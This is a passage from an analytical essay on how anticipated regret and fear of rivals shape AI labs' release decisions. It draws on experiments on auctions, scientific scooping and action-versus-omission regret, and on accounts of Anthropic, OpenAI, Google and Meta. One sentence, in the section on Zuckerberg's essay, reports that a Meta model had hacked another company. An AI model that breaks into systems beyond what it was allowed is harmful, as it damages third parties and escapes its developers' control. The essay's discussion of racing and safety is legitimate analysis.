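Cerrone and colleagues tested part of the theory in an online experiment that 943 people started. Each chose between £3.50 for certain and a one-in-five chance of £10. Most took the sure money, and 757 of them then decided whether to find out what the gamble would have paid. Anyone who preferred not to know had to copy a password of 20 random characters. Only 110 people did so, and the researchers classed them as regret-averse.

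The researchers then put people in pairs and asked again, but now a person would stay ignorant only if their partner also declined to learn. Each person had a separate gamble, so nobody had a reason to copy a partner who might know better. Participants also guessed what their partner had chosen.

Of the 107 regret-averse people who completed this part, 61 expected their partner to decline to learn the result, and 56 of those (92 per cent) also declined. The other 46 expected their partner to learn the result, and 20 of them (43 per cent) chose to learn it too, although all 20 had earlier copied out a password to avoid learning it.

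The 92 per cent is less impressive because these people had already declined once. The more informative result is that 43 per cent of those who expected their partner to learn switched to learning, compared with 8 per cent of those who expected their partner not to. But the researchers did not assign these expectations, so someone who had grown curious might have assumed that their partner was curious too.

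Participants also knew what their partner had chosen when alone, which allows a comparison that doesn't rely on their guesses. Among regret-averse people, 7 of 48 (15 per cent) now chose to learn the result when their partner had also avoided it, compared with 18 of 59 (31 per cent) when their partner had wanted to know. The difference is in the predicted direction but smaller.

More than half of the regret-averse people who expected their partner to learn the result still declined to learn it themselves. Cerrone and colleagues suggest that declining had little downside and that the partner might also have declined. People who were not regret-averse mostly wanted the result whatever they expected their partner to do, as the theory predicts. However, 97 per cent of them chose to learn it when they expected their partner to, compared with 68 per cent when they did not. The researchers suspect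 that some were being considerate.

For labs, this is evidence that other people's choices can affect how someone deals with possible regret. It does not show that people take a risk because a rival has taken it, since nobody in the pairs had to choose the gamble again. An earlier version of the experiment included that choice, but the researchers replaced it because people might follow a partner when unsure what was best, or to avoid earning less than the partner. Managers who follow a rival's launch could have either motive.

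Managers also cannot pay a small price to avoid learning about a rival's big launch, because it is in the news. In that respect, φ is close to 1 for a lab. But a lab can infer less about its own model from the rival's success than it could in the game, since one model may succeed where another would have failed.

### Losing an auction at an affordable price

Auction experiments are more like a race between labs because bidders must decide how much to give up for a better chance of winning. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A higher bid makes winning more likely but less profitable. Similarly, a lab that cuts its testing short is more likely to launch first but has a less reliable model to sell.

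Economists distinguish loser regret from winner regret in auctions. A bidder who loses may regret not bidding more after learning that the winning bid was below what the item was worth to them. A bidder who wins may regret bidding so much after learning that the next bid was far lower. Regret at being beaten corresponds to loser regret, while a lab that skipped tests to launch first and then found that its nearest rival was months behind would have the equivalent of winner regret.

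Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2007) proposed in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret* that people bid high because they expect loser regret. Their evidence came from an experiment described in detail in the manuscript version (Filiz and Ozbay, 2006). They put 96 New York University students into groups of four and gave each student a list of ten possible values, between 0 and 100, for an imaginary item. Each student wrote down a bid for each value. The researchers then picked one value at random and held the auction once, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds.

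The groups differed only in what the students knew they would hear afterwards:

| What bidders knew they would learn | Students | Average bid as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether they had won | 28 | 79% |
| Also the second-highest bid, if they won | 32 | 77% |
| Also the winning bid, if they lost | 36 | 87% |

In theory, a bidder who cared only about expected profit would bid 75 per cent of the item's value. Promising to tell losers the winning bid raised bids by about 8 percentage points over the first group. For an item worth 80, that means bidding about 70 instead of 63, which cuts a winner's profit from 17 to 10. Promising to tell winners the second-highest bid made no significant difference.

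Before they knew the result, the students also rated the emotions they expected to feel, on a scale from 1 to 9. Expected regret averaged 6.2 among those who would learn the winning bid if they lost, and 2.7 among those who would learn the second-highest bid if they won. Filiz and Ozbay concluded that people anticipate loser regret but not winner regret. They estimated from the bids that missing a one-dollar profit hurt about 1.2 times as much as gaining a dollar pleased, close to the κ of 1 in the two-lab example. Within the loser-feedback group, though, students' expected regret correlated only weakly with their bidding (0.26).

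In *Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok (2008) had each participant make 100 bidding decisions against two computerised opponents. After each decision, participants saw the results of ten auctions. Depending on their group, they also saw how much profit they had missed when they lost, how much more than necessary they had paid when they won, or both. Participants bid more when shown the missed profit and less when shown the overpayment.

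### Later tests of loser regret

Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, did not replicate the single-auction result with 624 students in Prague. The students bid against one computer, one person or three people, and a fourth version copied the original pencil-and-paper procedure. The table shows average bids as a share of value, with and without the promise that losers would learn the winning bid.

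| Version | Without the promise | With the promise |
|---|---|---|
| One computer opponent | 71% | 69% |
| One human opponent | 69% | 68% |
| Three human opponents | 76% | 79% |
| Copy of the original procedure | 81% | 81% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The replication involved 96 students, compared with 64 in the original comparison, and the stakes were higher. The team calculated that samples of that size had at least a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The participants came from a different country and most studied economics or business, but the team found no consistent effect among other students either.

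Katuščák and colleagues also reviewed experiments with repeated auctions. These generally found that telling losers the winning bid raises later bids, but most found no difference in first-round bids. People may therefore respond to regret they have already felt, or learn from the results, without anticipating regret.

Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Regret and Feedback Information in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions"*, repeated part of the experiment by Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Katok at two American universities, once online and once in person at each. They compared people who received both kinds of feedback with people who received only the loser's kind, so they tested winner regret but not loser regret. In the original, the added feedback lowered bids by 4 percentage points. In the four new runs, it lowered them by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and only one of the differences was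 statistically significant. The results make a small effect of winner regret plausible.

Hejazi Nia (2016), in *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices*, estimated both kinds of regret from real bids on eBay. A simulation based on those estimates found that eBay's revenue would rise by 24 per cent if bidders felt no regret. If that is right, regret lowered bids on balance, whereas loser regret alone would raise them. The estimate depends on a detailed model of how eBay bidders think. It is also weak evidence about sealed bids, because eBay bidders can raise their bids during the auction.

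The single-auction evidence for anticipated loser regret is therefore weak. The repeated auctions may be a better guide to labs, whose managers launch one model after another and remember how the last race ended. They usually get both kinds of feedback. If they lose, they know the rival's launch date, and if they win, they eventually see how long the rival took to catch up. A lab that found it had launched several months earlier than it needed to might test for longer next time.

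The auctions in these experiments also differ from a race between labs because losing bidders paid nothing, while a lab that comes second has already paid to train its model. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, note that economists have modelled research races as contests in which even the losers forfeit what they spent. A manager who lost such a race could regret having entered, as well as having been too slow. A lab that tests too little also puts other people at risk, whereas a student who bid too much gave up only their own profit.

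### What coming second costs scientists

Managers can also release too early because they overestimate how much coming second would hurt them. Section 2 showed that overestimating a rival's chances leads to the same choice as giving extra weight to regret. Scientists similarly fear being "scooped", which means another team publishes their discovery first, and researchers in one field have checked how accurate this fear is.

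Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used records from the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require the deposit before publication, and the data bank usually hides it from competitors for two to six months, until the paper is due to appear. Two teams that deposited the same structure before either deposit became public had been in a race, generally without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. Both teams had already finished their work, so differences in how their papers fared mostly reflect the order of publication. The winners were hard to predict, and the researchers adjusted for differences between the teams in case stronger teams won more often.

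The second paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the first, or 44 per cent of their combined citations. In a winner-takes-all race, it would have received none. It was also nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal.

Hill and Stein then surveyed 822 structural biologists. They asked the biologists to imagine having just finished a promising project, to estimate the chance that someone would publish it first, and to say what would happen if a competitor did so in the journal *Science*. Because that scenario involves an important result and an early defeat, Hill and Stein also calculated the real figures for the races that most resembled it.

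| | All races | Races most like the scenario | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a competitor publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing the paper | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

The two errors compound each other. A 27 per cent chance of losing 59 per cent of the citations is an expected loss of about 16 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent using the figures from the similar races. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

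The scientists' estimate of the risk may be less mistaken than it looks, because the data bank shows only races for nearly identical structures, and they may also have been thinking of papers that overlapped with theirs in other ways. That would not explain why they expected to lose so many citations. The scientists also forecast only a professional loss in the survey, and were not asked whether they expected to feel regret.

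Fear of losing may also affect the quality of the work. According to Kellogg Insight, Hill and Stein found that teams in the most competitive races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, and produced significantly lower-quality work. This fits the idea that scientists rush because they fear a competitor, though the proteins also differed in importance.

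How far AI managers share the scientists' pessimism is unknown, and citations are a poor guide to revenue. Readers can cite both papers, while a customer who has built a product on one company's model may not want to pay for another. On the other hand, the second paper received a good share of the credit even though it had little new to offer, since a protein has only one correct structure. A second AI model, by contrast, can be better or cheaper than the first.

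A team that falls behind can also change its plans. Hill and Stein looked at teams that had collected their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a competitor published. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten after depositing. They tended to include more structures, say more about what the protein does, and use the winner's published structure to work out their own. They still received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners, although the comparison is uncertain because other teams may have given up. A lab that came second could likewise study the winning model and spend the extra time on testing, but it might not recover everything it lost.

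The harm from losing also depends on who loses. When a well-known scientific team beat a lesser-known one, it received 65 per cent of their combined citations. When the lesser-known team won, it received only 46 per cent, so the well-known team was cited more despite coming second. Losing also reduced citations to newcomers' later work by 34 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for experienced scientists. If customers and investors behave like readers of scientific papers, a new lab has more reason to fear a rival's launch than an established lab does.

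## Labs that held back and labs that hurried

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed and chose not to release it. The company was then about a year old, with roughly 50 employees. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, though *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME magazine, puts the end of training in the summer. According to Perrigo, Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he worried about the consequences and chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

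### What Amodei said about holding back

In its first public explanation, a brief one in March 2023, Anthropic said it had decided to use Claude for safety research first and was releasing the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic did not mention any cost to the business.

Amodei discussed the decision further with TIME in 2024. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo writes that Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The word "regret" in the article is Perrigo's. He writes that many Silicon Valley entrepreneurs would see such a missed opportunity as "the regret of a lifetime", and estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

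On a February 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei himself called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". He no longer expressed doubt about whether it had been right. The host had just told him that the public distrusts anyone who claims to be doing good, and Amodei offered the decision as evidence that Anthropic means what it says. He therefore had a reason to stress its cost, since a costly decision is stronger evidence.

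He did not say in either interview that he regretted holding back. "Not totally clear-cut" could hint at regret over being beaten, but it could equally mean he was unsure whether the delay had done any good, since the race began anyway.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The amount of regret depends on what a release would have brought, and Claude might not have matched ChatGPT's success. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose reported that OpenAI had around 375 employees at the start of 2023 and that ChatGPT still went down often for lack of processing power. A company with 50 people might have struggled to serve as many users. Being first did not guarantee success either. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot came out months before ChatGPT and flopped, and another of Meta's AI projects, Galactica, lasted three days.

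Anthropic also recovered much of what it lost. According to a June 2026 Reuters report republished by Inside Retail, the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, much as the structural biologists in the previous section built on the work of the teams that had beaten them. In late 2025, an update to Anthropic's coding tool shifted the competition in the company's favour. By April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer was writing to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

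### Whether the restraint slowed anyone

Amodei says that because Anthropic waited, "the world probably gained a few months". The Reuters report, based on four people familiar with the matter, complicates this claim. OpenAI was working on chat assistants during 2022, and at one point its managers considered launching one in March 2023 with its next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told employees to get a competing product ready as fast as they could. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled.

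Roose had published a similar story in February 2023, without naming Anthropic as the cause. Some OpenAI executives worried that rivals might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. They also thought that launching an older model early would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Neither report mentions regret, but executives who imagine waiting and losing, and act to prevent it, are doing roughly what the theory of anticipated regret describes.

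Whether Anthropic's restraint slowed the race depends on what one compares it with.

| What might have happened instead | When a hit chatbot might have appeared | Compared with 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude when training ends | Late summer 2022 | About three months earlier |
| Anthropic holds Claude and OpenAI hears no rumours | March 2023 | Three to four months later |

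Amodei has the first alternative in mind, and his estimate is reasonable if Claude would have set off the same frenzy. Under the second, Anthropic seems to have brought the race forward by building Claude, even though it didn't release the model. Both can be true, but the second is less certain because OpenAI had only considered the March date and another company could have moved first.

OpenAI may also have been hurrying to beat a company that had no plans to launch. By Amodei's account, Anthropic waited until someone else had released a chatbot before it felt free to release its own. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that Altman had heard this. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two competing labs mathematically and finds that voluntary promises to delay can hold only if each lab can see whether the other is keeping them. The rumour of Anthropic's chatbot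 alarmed OpenAI, and Anthropic's restraint could do little to reassure it because Anthropic did not explain its decision in public until the following March.

OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a huge success. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. According to New York Times reporting reposted by Barrington Hills Observer (2023), Altman and his colleagues did not appreciate what they were about to release. Hope of a huge success therefore can't explain much of the hurry. Fear of being upstaged and the wish for feedback explain it better.

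It is unclear how much the hurry reduced safety. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of a model from 2020. OpenAI had already spent months testing the more powerful GPT-4 and did not rush it out in November. But many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, as The Decoder notes, but kept it from the public because it was unreliable and socially biased. About a week after ChatGPT appeared, employees at a company meeting asked whether this was "a missed opportunity for Google". According to CNBC's report of the meeting, which Newsio (2022) republished, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI work, answered that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to be able to trust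 its answers. Dean said the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving "more conservatively". He also said that the models "can make stuff up" and that the technology was not ready for a broad launch. Pichai said Google had to be "bold and responsible" and balance the two.

This argument is sound in terms of expected value. Billions of people used Google's search engine, while ChatGPT had just reached its first million users, so the same foolish answer would have done Google more damage. In 2016, users quickly got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist statements, and Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* (2023) says that such episodes made the tech giants reluctant to release their most advanced systems. Google could therefore hold back a model that OpenAI would release at the same level of risk, even if managers at both companies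 felt regret in the same way.

The caution did not last long. Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and sped up many of its AI products. By late January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) was describing Silicon Valley's "sudden willingness to consider taking more reputational risk". In February, Google demonstrated its own chatbot, Bard, but the event went badly and Mollman (2023) reported it as "demoralizing", and in March employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans. The New York Times, which later interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers about that year, reported that fears of rogue chatbots and legal trouble had slowed the tech companies before ChatGPT, but that an instinct to be "first or biggest or richest" took over afterwards (quoted in New Savanna, 2023).

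Chatbots had hardly become more truthful between December and February, but waiting had become less valuable to Google because a rival was winning users and analysts were asking whether language models would take some of its search business. Google had also learned that many people would use a chatbot that made things up. That was a good reason to revise its estimate of reputational damage, and it would have influenced even a manager who felt no regret. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of the new information and the commercial threat from those of any dread of falling further behind.

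Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been blunter than Pichai or Dean were at the time. In a December 2025 talk at Stanford, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that Google "for sure messed up". Google researchers had published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, eight years earlier. Brin said the company then underinvested in the computing power to develop it and was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He added that OpenAI "ran with it, which good for them".

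Later in the same talk, a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Brin cited Google Glass, the company's computer worn as spectacles, which he thought he had tried to sell before it was cheap or polished enough. He said he had "jumped the gun", and that once a company has announced a product, rising costs and expectations force it to deliver by a certain date. So Brin blames Google for waiting too long with one product and himself for rushing another. He had also criticised a rushed AI product, saying in March 2024 that Google had "definitely messed up" the way its Gemini model handled race in the pictures it generated, as reported in Fortune's *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (2024).

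Brin took responsibility for the decisions and thought different ones would have been better. That is most of what Zeelenberg and Pieters mean by regret, though Brin did not call it that. It is safer to infer regret in his case than in Amodei's.

It is unclear whether Google would have done better by releasing LaMDA in 2021 or 2022. Bard's problems suggest that Dean's worries were justified, but Google built Bard in a hurry, so it is a poor guide to how a patient launch would have gone. By holding back, Google also missed out on user feedback, a drawback Dean did not mention at the meeting. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, but that two years of feedback from people using its models had given OpenAI a real advantage. A staged release might have brought Google some of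 that feedback with less risk to its reputation than a full release.

Brin is also judging with hindsight. If OpenAI's own employees guessed 100,000 users at most, Google's managers could hardly have known what they were giving up. Their decision may have been reasonable at the time and still have left a large regret in the quantitative sense.

### OpenAI's code red in December 2025

Qi reports that Altman declared a code red at OpenAI in December 2025, three years after Google's. Google's Gemini had by then overtaken ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and OpenAI moved resources away from planned products to speed up its response.

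This hurry differed from that of November 2022, when fear of a rival brought a launch forward by months. A code red that moves resources from one product to another costs the company whatever the postponed product would have earned. It need not put the public at greater risk unless the faster work includes a release with less testing, and Qi does not report one. The episode is good evidence that being overtaken changes what a lab works on, but weaker evidence that it changes how much danger the lab will accept.

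Qi treats the code red as the natural result of a race in which the first lab to release takes the larger share of the market, with no role for regret. In the model, a product improves with time, though more and more slowly, and later income is worth less, so a lab with no rivals would wait for some best moment to release. If there are two labs, and the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market and the other 40, going first is worthwhile once the product reaches two-thirds of its value at the best moment, because 60 per cent of two-thirds equals 40 per cent of the whole. If the first lab got 80 per cent, releasing would be worthwhile at only a quarter of that value. Each lab knows that the other is making the same calculation, so neither waits for the best moment.

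The result depends on how large the advantage of being first is and how long it lasts. The lead in this industry has changed hands often. Anthropic lost the consumer market and then pulled ahead in coding, and Google, which had been too scared to release a chatbot, passed OpenAI on benchmarks three years later. A lab that believed the first mover would keep 80 per cent of the market, when the true share was 60, would release far too early even if it cared only about its own profits. Structural biologists similarly overestimated how much being scooped would hurt them, but nobody has measured whether AI executives make the same sort of mistake.

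### Investing too little and losing a month

Brin's complaint about computing power concerns a decision labs make long before any release. Companies must order chips and data centres years ahead, without knowing future demand. Brin, looking back, thinks the error was spending too little. Amodei has warned about spending too much. "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?" he asked, in remarks Fortune quotes, adding that a business should bring in cash rather than burn it.

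The two men may both be right about their own companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have far more cash than Anthropic, as Perrigo pointed out in 2024, so Google could survive a few years of wasted spending that might ruin a smaller lab. Google's worst plausible regret is having built too little, while a company that borrows heavily could most regret having built too much.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the strongest public case against delay. In a 6,500-word essay of August 2026, he wrote that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could add "significant risk to American leadership" (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He told Axios that he was more worried about centralised control of AI than about any of the specific risks others raise. He also wanted labs and the government to work closely instead of following "a rigid process and review timeline", according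 to Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China*. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026).

Zuckerberg was objecting to delays that a government might impose, but he did not refuse to delay a particular model. He also promised that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them. In the passages that Axios quotes, he speaks of risk and leadership but not of regret. Meta has a commercial interest in his argument, since loose rules for open models would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Citizen Digital.

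Part of the essay's case is that technology leads now last only weeks. That could be a reason to worry less about a month's delay, because a lab can win back a lead about as fast as a rival can take it. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger if early leads grow by themselves, which they might now that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A month lost at the wrong moment could then be very hard to make up.

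Meta, by contrast, was publishing the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and planned to do the same for a version of a larger model within weeks. It could not recall the weights once they were published, and the government did not plan to check them first. The Trump administration told developers that month that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg urges US to ease AI rules*.

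### The fear that China will not pause

Governments have adopted the same fear on behalf of their countries. In September 2026 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had written that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

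Bessent's second remark implies that no other loss could be as large as letting China get ahead. A government that accepted this and followed the minimax regret rule would race, however unlikely China was to overtake. But this leaves out the possibility of a worse disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. If the government includes that kind of disaster, the possible regret from racing is at least as large as from pausing, and the rule no longer settles which to choose.

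His first remark is harder to answer. If China would build the same dangerous systems anyway, an American pause might not remove much of the danger, and it would also give up America's lead. Anthropic used a similar argument about rival companies in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. But the argument assumes that the other side's choice is fixed. If China is racing partly because America is, a pause could change the odds that China builds these systems, and a calculation that holds those odds constant would leave out the main benefit of pausing.

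Amodei described the same problem among companies in 2024, when he compared his decision about Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. His own conduct doesn't quite fit that game, because Anthropic held its model while everyone else was holding theirs and released it only after OpenAI had released one. This is closer to the regret game of the previous section, where two labs can both be content to wait as long as neither goes first. To slow down, labs in a regret game would only need to see each other waiting, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma would also need somebody to punish any lab that stopped waiting. Axios reports that lab leaders are now asking governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint on all of them.

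## Regret at causing harm: acts, omissions and harms no one lives to regret

The executives in the previous section mostly worried about losing to someone else. Managers who release a model that then injures people would instead regret having helped cause the harm. Psychologists have often found that people expect to regret a bad result more if it came from something they did than if it came from leaving things alone. For a lab, that would favour caution, provided that releasing a model counts as doing something and holding it as leaving things alone.

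### Acting and leaving things alone

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the standard demonstration in 1982. Paul owns shares in company A, considers switching to company B and decides against it, then finds that he would be $1,200 better off if he had switched. George switched from company B to company A and finds that he would be $1,200 better off if he had stayed. *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002) recounts that a large majority of participants thought George would feel more regret, although both men now own the same shares and have missed the same amount. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people find it easier to imagine undoing something unusual, and that acting is usually more unusual than not acting.

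The result has held up well for investments. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, gave a version of the story to 62 Israeli students, and 68 per cent thought the investor who had not acted would feel less bad about missing out. But the result depends on what people regard as normal. Feldman and Albarracín, in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, presented Paul and George as traders at a firm and varied the firm's culture. When the firm rewarded caution, 88 per cent of participants expected George to feel more regret. When it rewarded initiative, only 56 per cent did. In a second experiment, which described the habits of the traders' colleagues, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent. Managers at a lab that releases a model every few weeks may therefore not particularly dread releasing another.

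Expected regret also depends on a person's habits. Feldman and Albarracín describe an older study of two drivers robbed by hitchhikers. Of 138 people, 88 per cent thought the driver who almost never gave lifts would feel more regret, but 77 per cent thought others would be harsher on the driver who often did. If labs are similar, managers who rarely take such risks have the most regret to fear from a harmful release, while the public would put more blame on those who often take them.

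Anticipated regret also depends on what the person was doing beforehand. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, found that participants expected clearly more regret over reversing an earlier choice, such as leaving one employer for another, than over keeping to it. When the person started with nothing, the study found no significant difference between acting and not acting, for instance between taking a job and turning it down. The groups had only about 40 people each. Still, cancelling an announced launch would reverse an earlier choice, so a lab's managers might see holding the model back as the act.

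### When the bad result is harm to others

Paul and George only lost money. Ritov and Baron's 1990 vaccination study is closer to a release decision, because either choice could kill. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but could kill some children. They gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most people's answers were well below 9. These reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk at all.

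A parent whose limit is 5 treats one death from the vaccine as being as bad as two from the flu. The arithmetic is the same as counting a regret twice, which can reverse a lab's decision (Section 2). A lab that reasoned like this parent would withhold a medical model until the deaths it might cause were fewer than half those it might prevent.

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012), Ritov and Baron also report that people were even more reluctant to vaccinate when they knew that only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine but had no test to identify them, even though the overall risk was the same. Managers with half of their safety tests unfinished are in a similar position, since they know they are missing a fact that would settle the matter.

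Critics doubted that the vaccination studies revealed a general bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports that some thought participants should simply have chosen whether to vaccinate, instead of working out a tolerable death rate. A later review, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 21 samples and found a moderate preference for harm by omission, of 0.45 standard deviations. The plausible range was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger when people judged blame than when they made decisions.

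The vaccination study measured only choices, but Jamison and colleagues asked about regret in an experiment with 313 people. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it. Participants judged the recommendation more immoral but expected slightly more regret from the player who kept silent. The player meant to do harm, which a lab normally does not, and participants may have thought that someone who harms others deliberately is unlikely to regret it. Even so, the evidence that people regret harming others through action more than through inaction is weaker than the fame of the investor story suggests.

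A release is also hard to classify as an act or an omission, because managers who launch an undertested model have acted but have also failed to finish the tests. Which of the two they think about later may depend on what they were paying attention to when they decided. In *What You See is What You Regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues had people bet on one of 36 numbers. Those who lost regretted not choosing the winning number more than they regretted choosing their own. Both regrets tended to be stronger when the winning number had been on a list of "hot" numbers, and weaker when that list was long. By analogy, managers would regret skipping one particular test more if they had voted it down than if they had never discussed it.

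### After an earlier failure

Nothing has gone wrong before Paul and George make their decisions. Zeelenberg and colleagues studied decisions that follow a bad outcome, using a story about two football coaches whose teams have both just lost 4–0. For the next match, one coach fields three new players and the other keeps the same team. Both lose 3–0. Some participants instead read that the teams had won their earlier match, and others read nothing about it. The table combines three experiments, with 130 people in each row.

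| Earlier match | Expected more regret from the coach who changed the team | Expected more regret from the coach who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% |
| Not mentioned | 78% | 22% |
| Lost | 31% | 69% |

After a defeat, participants also thought the coach who changed nothing was more responsible for the next defeat than the coach who made a change, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in regret. The reversal appeared only when the first defeat was informative. When an amateur team had lost to other amateurs, 38 of 50 people expected the coach who changed nothing to feel more regret, compared with 27 of 50 when the team had lost to professionals, as any amateur team would.

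Applied to a lab, these results give different predictions for managers with different histories, though nobody has tested them on managers.

| What happened before | Leaving things alone means | What managers would expect to regret more |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has never released such a model | Holding | Releasing and causing harm |
| Several releases went well | Releasing on schedule | Breaking the habit and being beaten |
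| A release caused harm | Releasing as before | Causing harm again in the same way |
| A hold let a rival win | Holding as before | Being beaten again in the same way |

An earlier failure can therefore make a lab more or less careful, depending on the kind of failure. A change can also reduce regret without working. The coach with three new players lost by the same score as the other coach, but people expected him to feel better about it because he had tried something. After an incident, managers could protect themselves from regret by reorganising the safety team, even if the next model were just as dangerous. If they could blame the incident on freak circumstances, they might feel little need to change anything, like the amateurs who lost to professionals.

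### Looking back after many years

The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec argued in 1994 that time also shifts regret from things people did to things they failed to do. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, for their biggest regret of each kind, both from the past week and from their whole lives. Fifty-three per cent regretted the action more than the inaction when looking back on the past week, but only 16 per cent did when looking back on their whole lives.

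Later studies found weaker evidence that regret shifts from actions to inaction over time. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) used answers from 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Of those asked about the last few days, 58 per cent regretted an action more than an inaction, compared with 51 per cent of those asked about their lives. Some visitors were probably children, whose regrets have had little time to grow. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four of the original studies with 988 people. It confirmed three, with smaller effects, but did not confirm the one from Ithaca. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, adults listed more lifetime regrets about inaction, but their regrets about actions were slightly more intense.

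If the shift is real, managers who imagine next month's headlines would fear a harmful release, while those who imagine their own retirement would worry more about what they never built. Richardson and Gilovich give two reasons for the shift. People exaggerate how well the option they passed up would have gone, and the worries that held them back come to seem less serious. Both could distort how a lab remembers a model it withheld. An old model looks harmless beside newer ones, so withholding it comes to look foolish whether or not it was justified at the time. But thinking further ahead doesn't always make people favour release, because an engineer who failed to object to a dangerous launch would also have an omission to regret.

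### Causing harm without fault

The regret discussed so far involves the thought that another decision would have been better. In a 1976 paper on moral luck, the philosopher Bernard Williams described agent-regret, which doesn't require that thought. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of the death can regret it, but the driver's regret includes the thought that he did it. His friends will tell him he is not to blame, and they are right, yet they would think less of him if he agreed too readily. People who feel agent-regret often want to make amends, even when they owe nothing.

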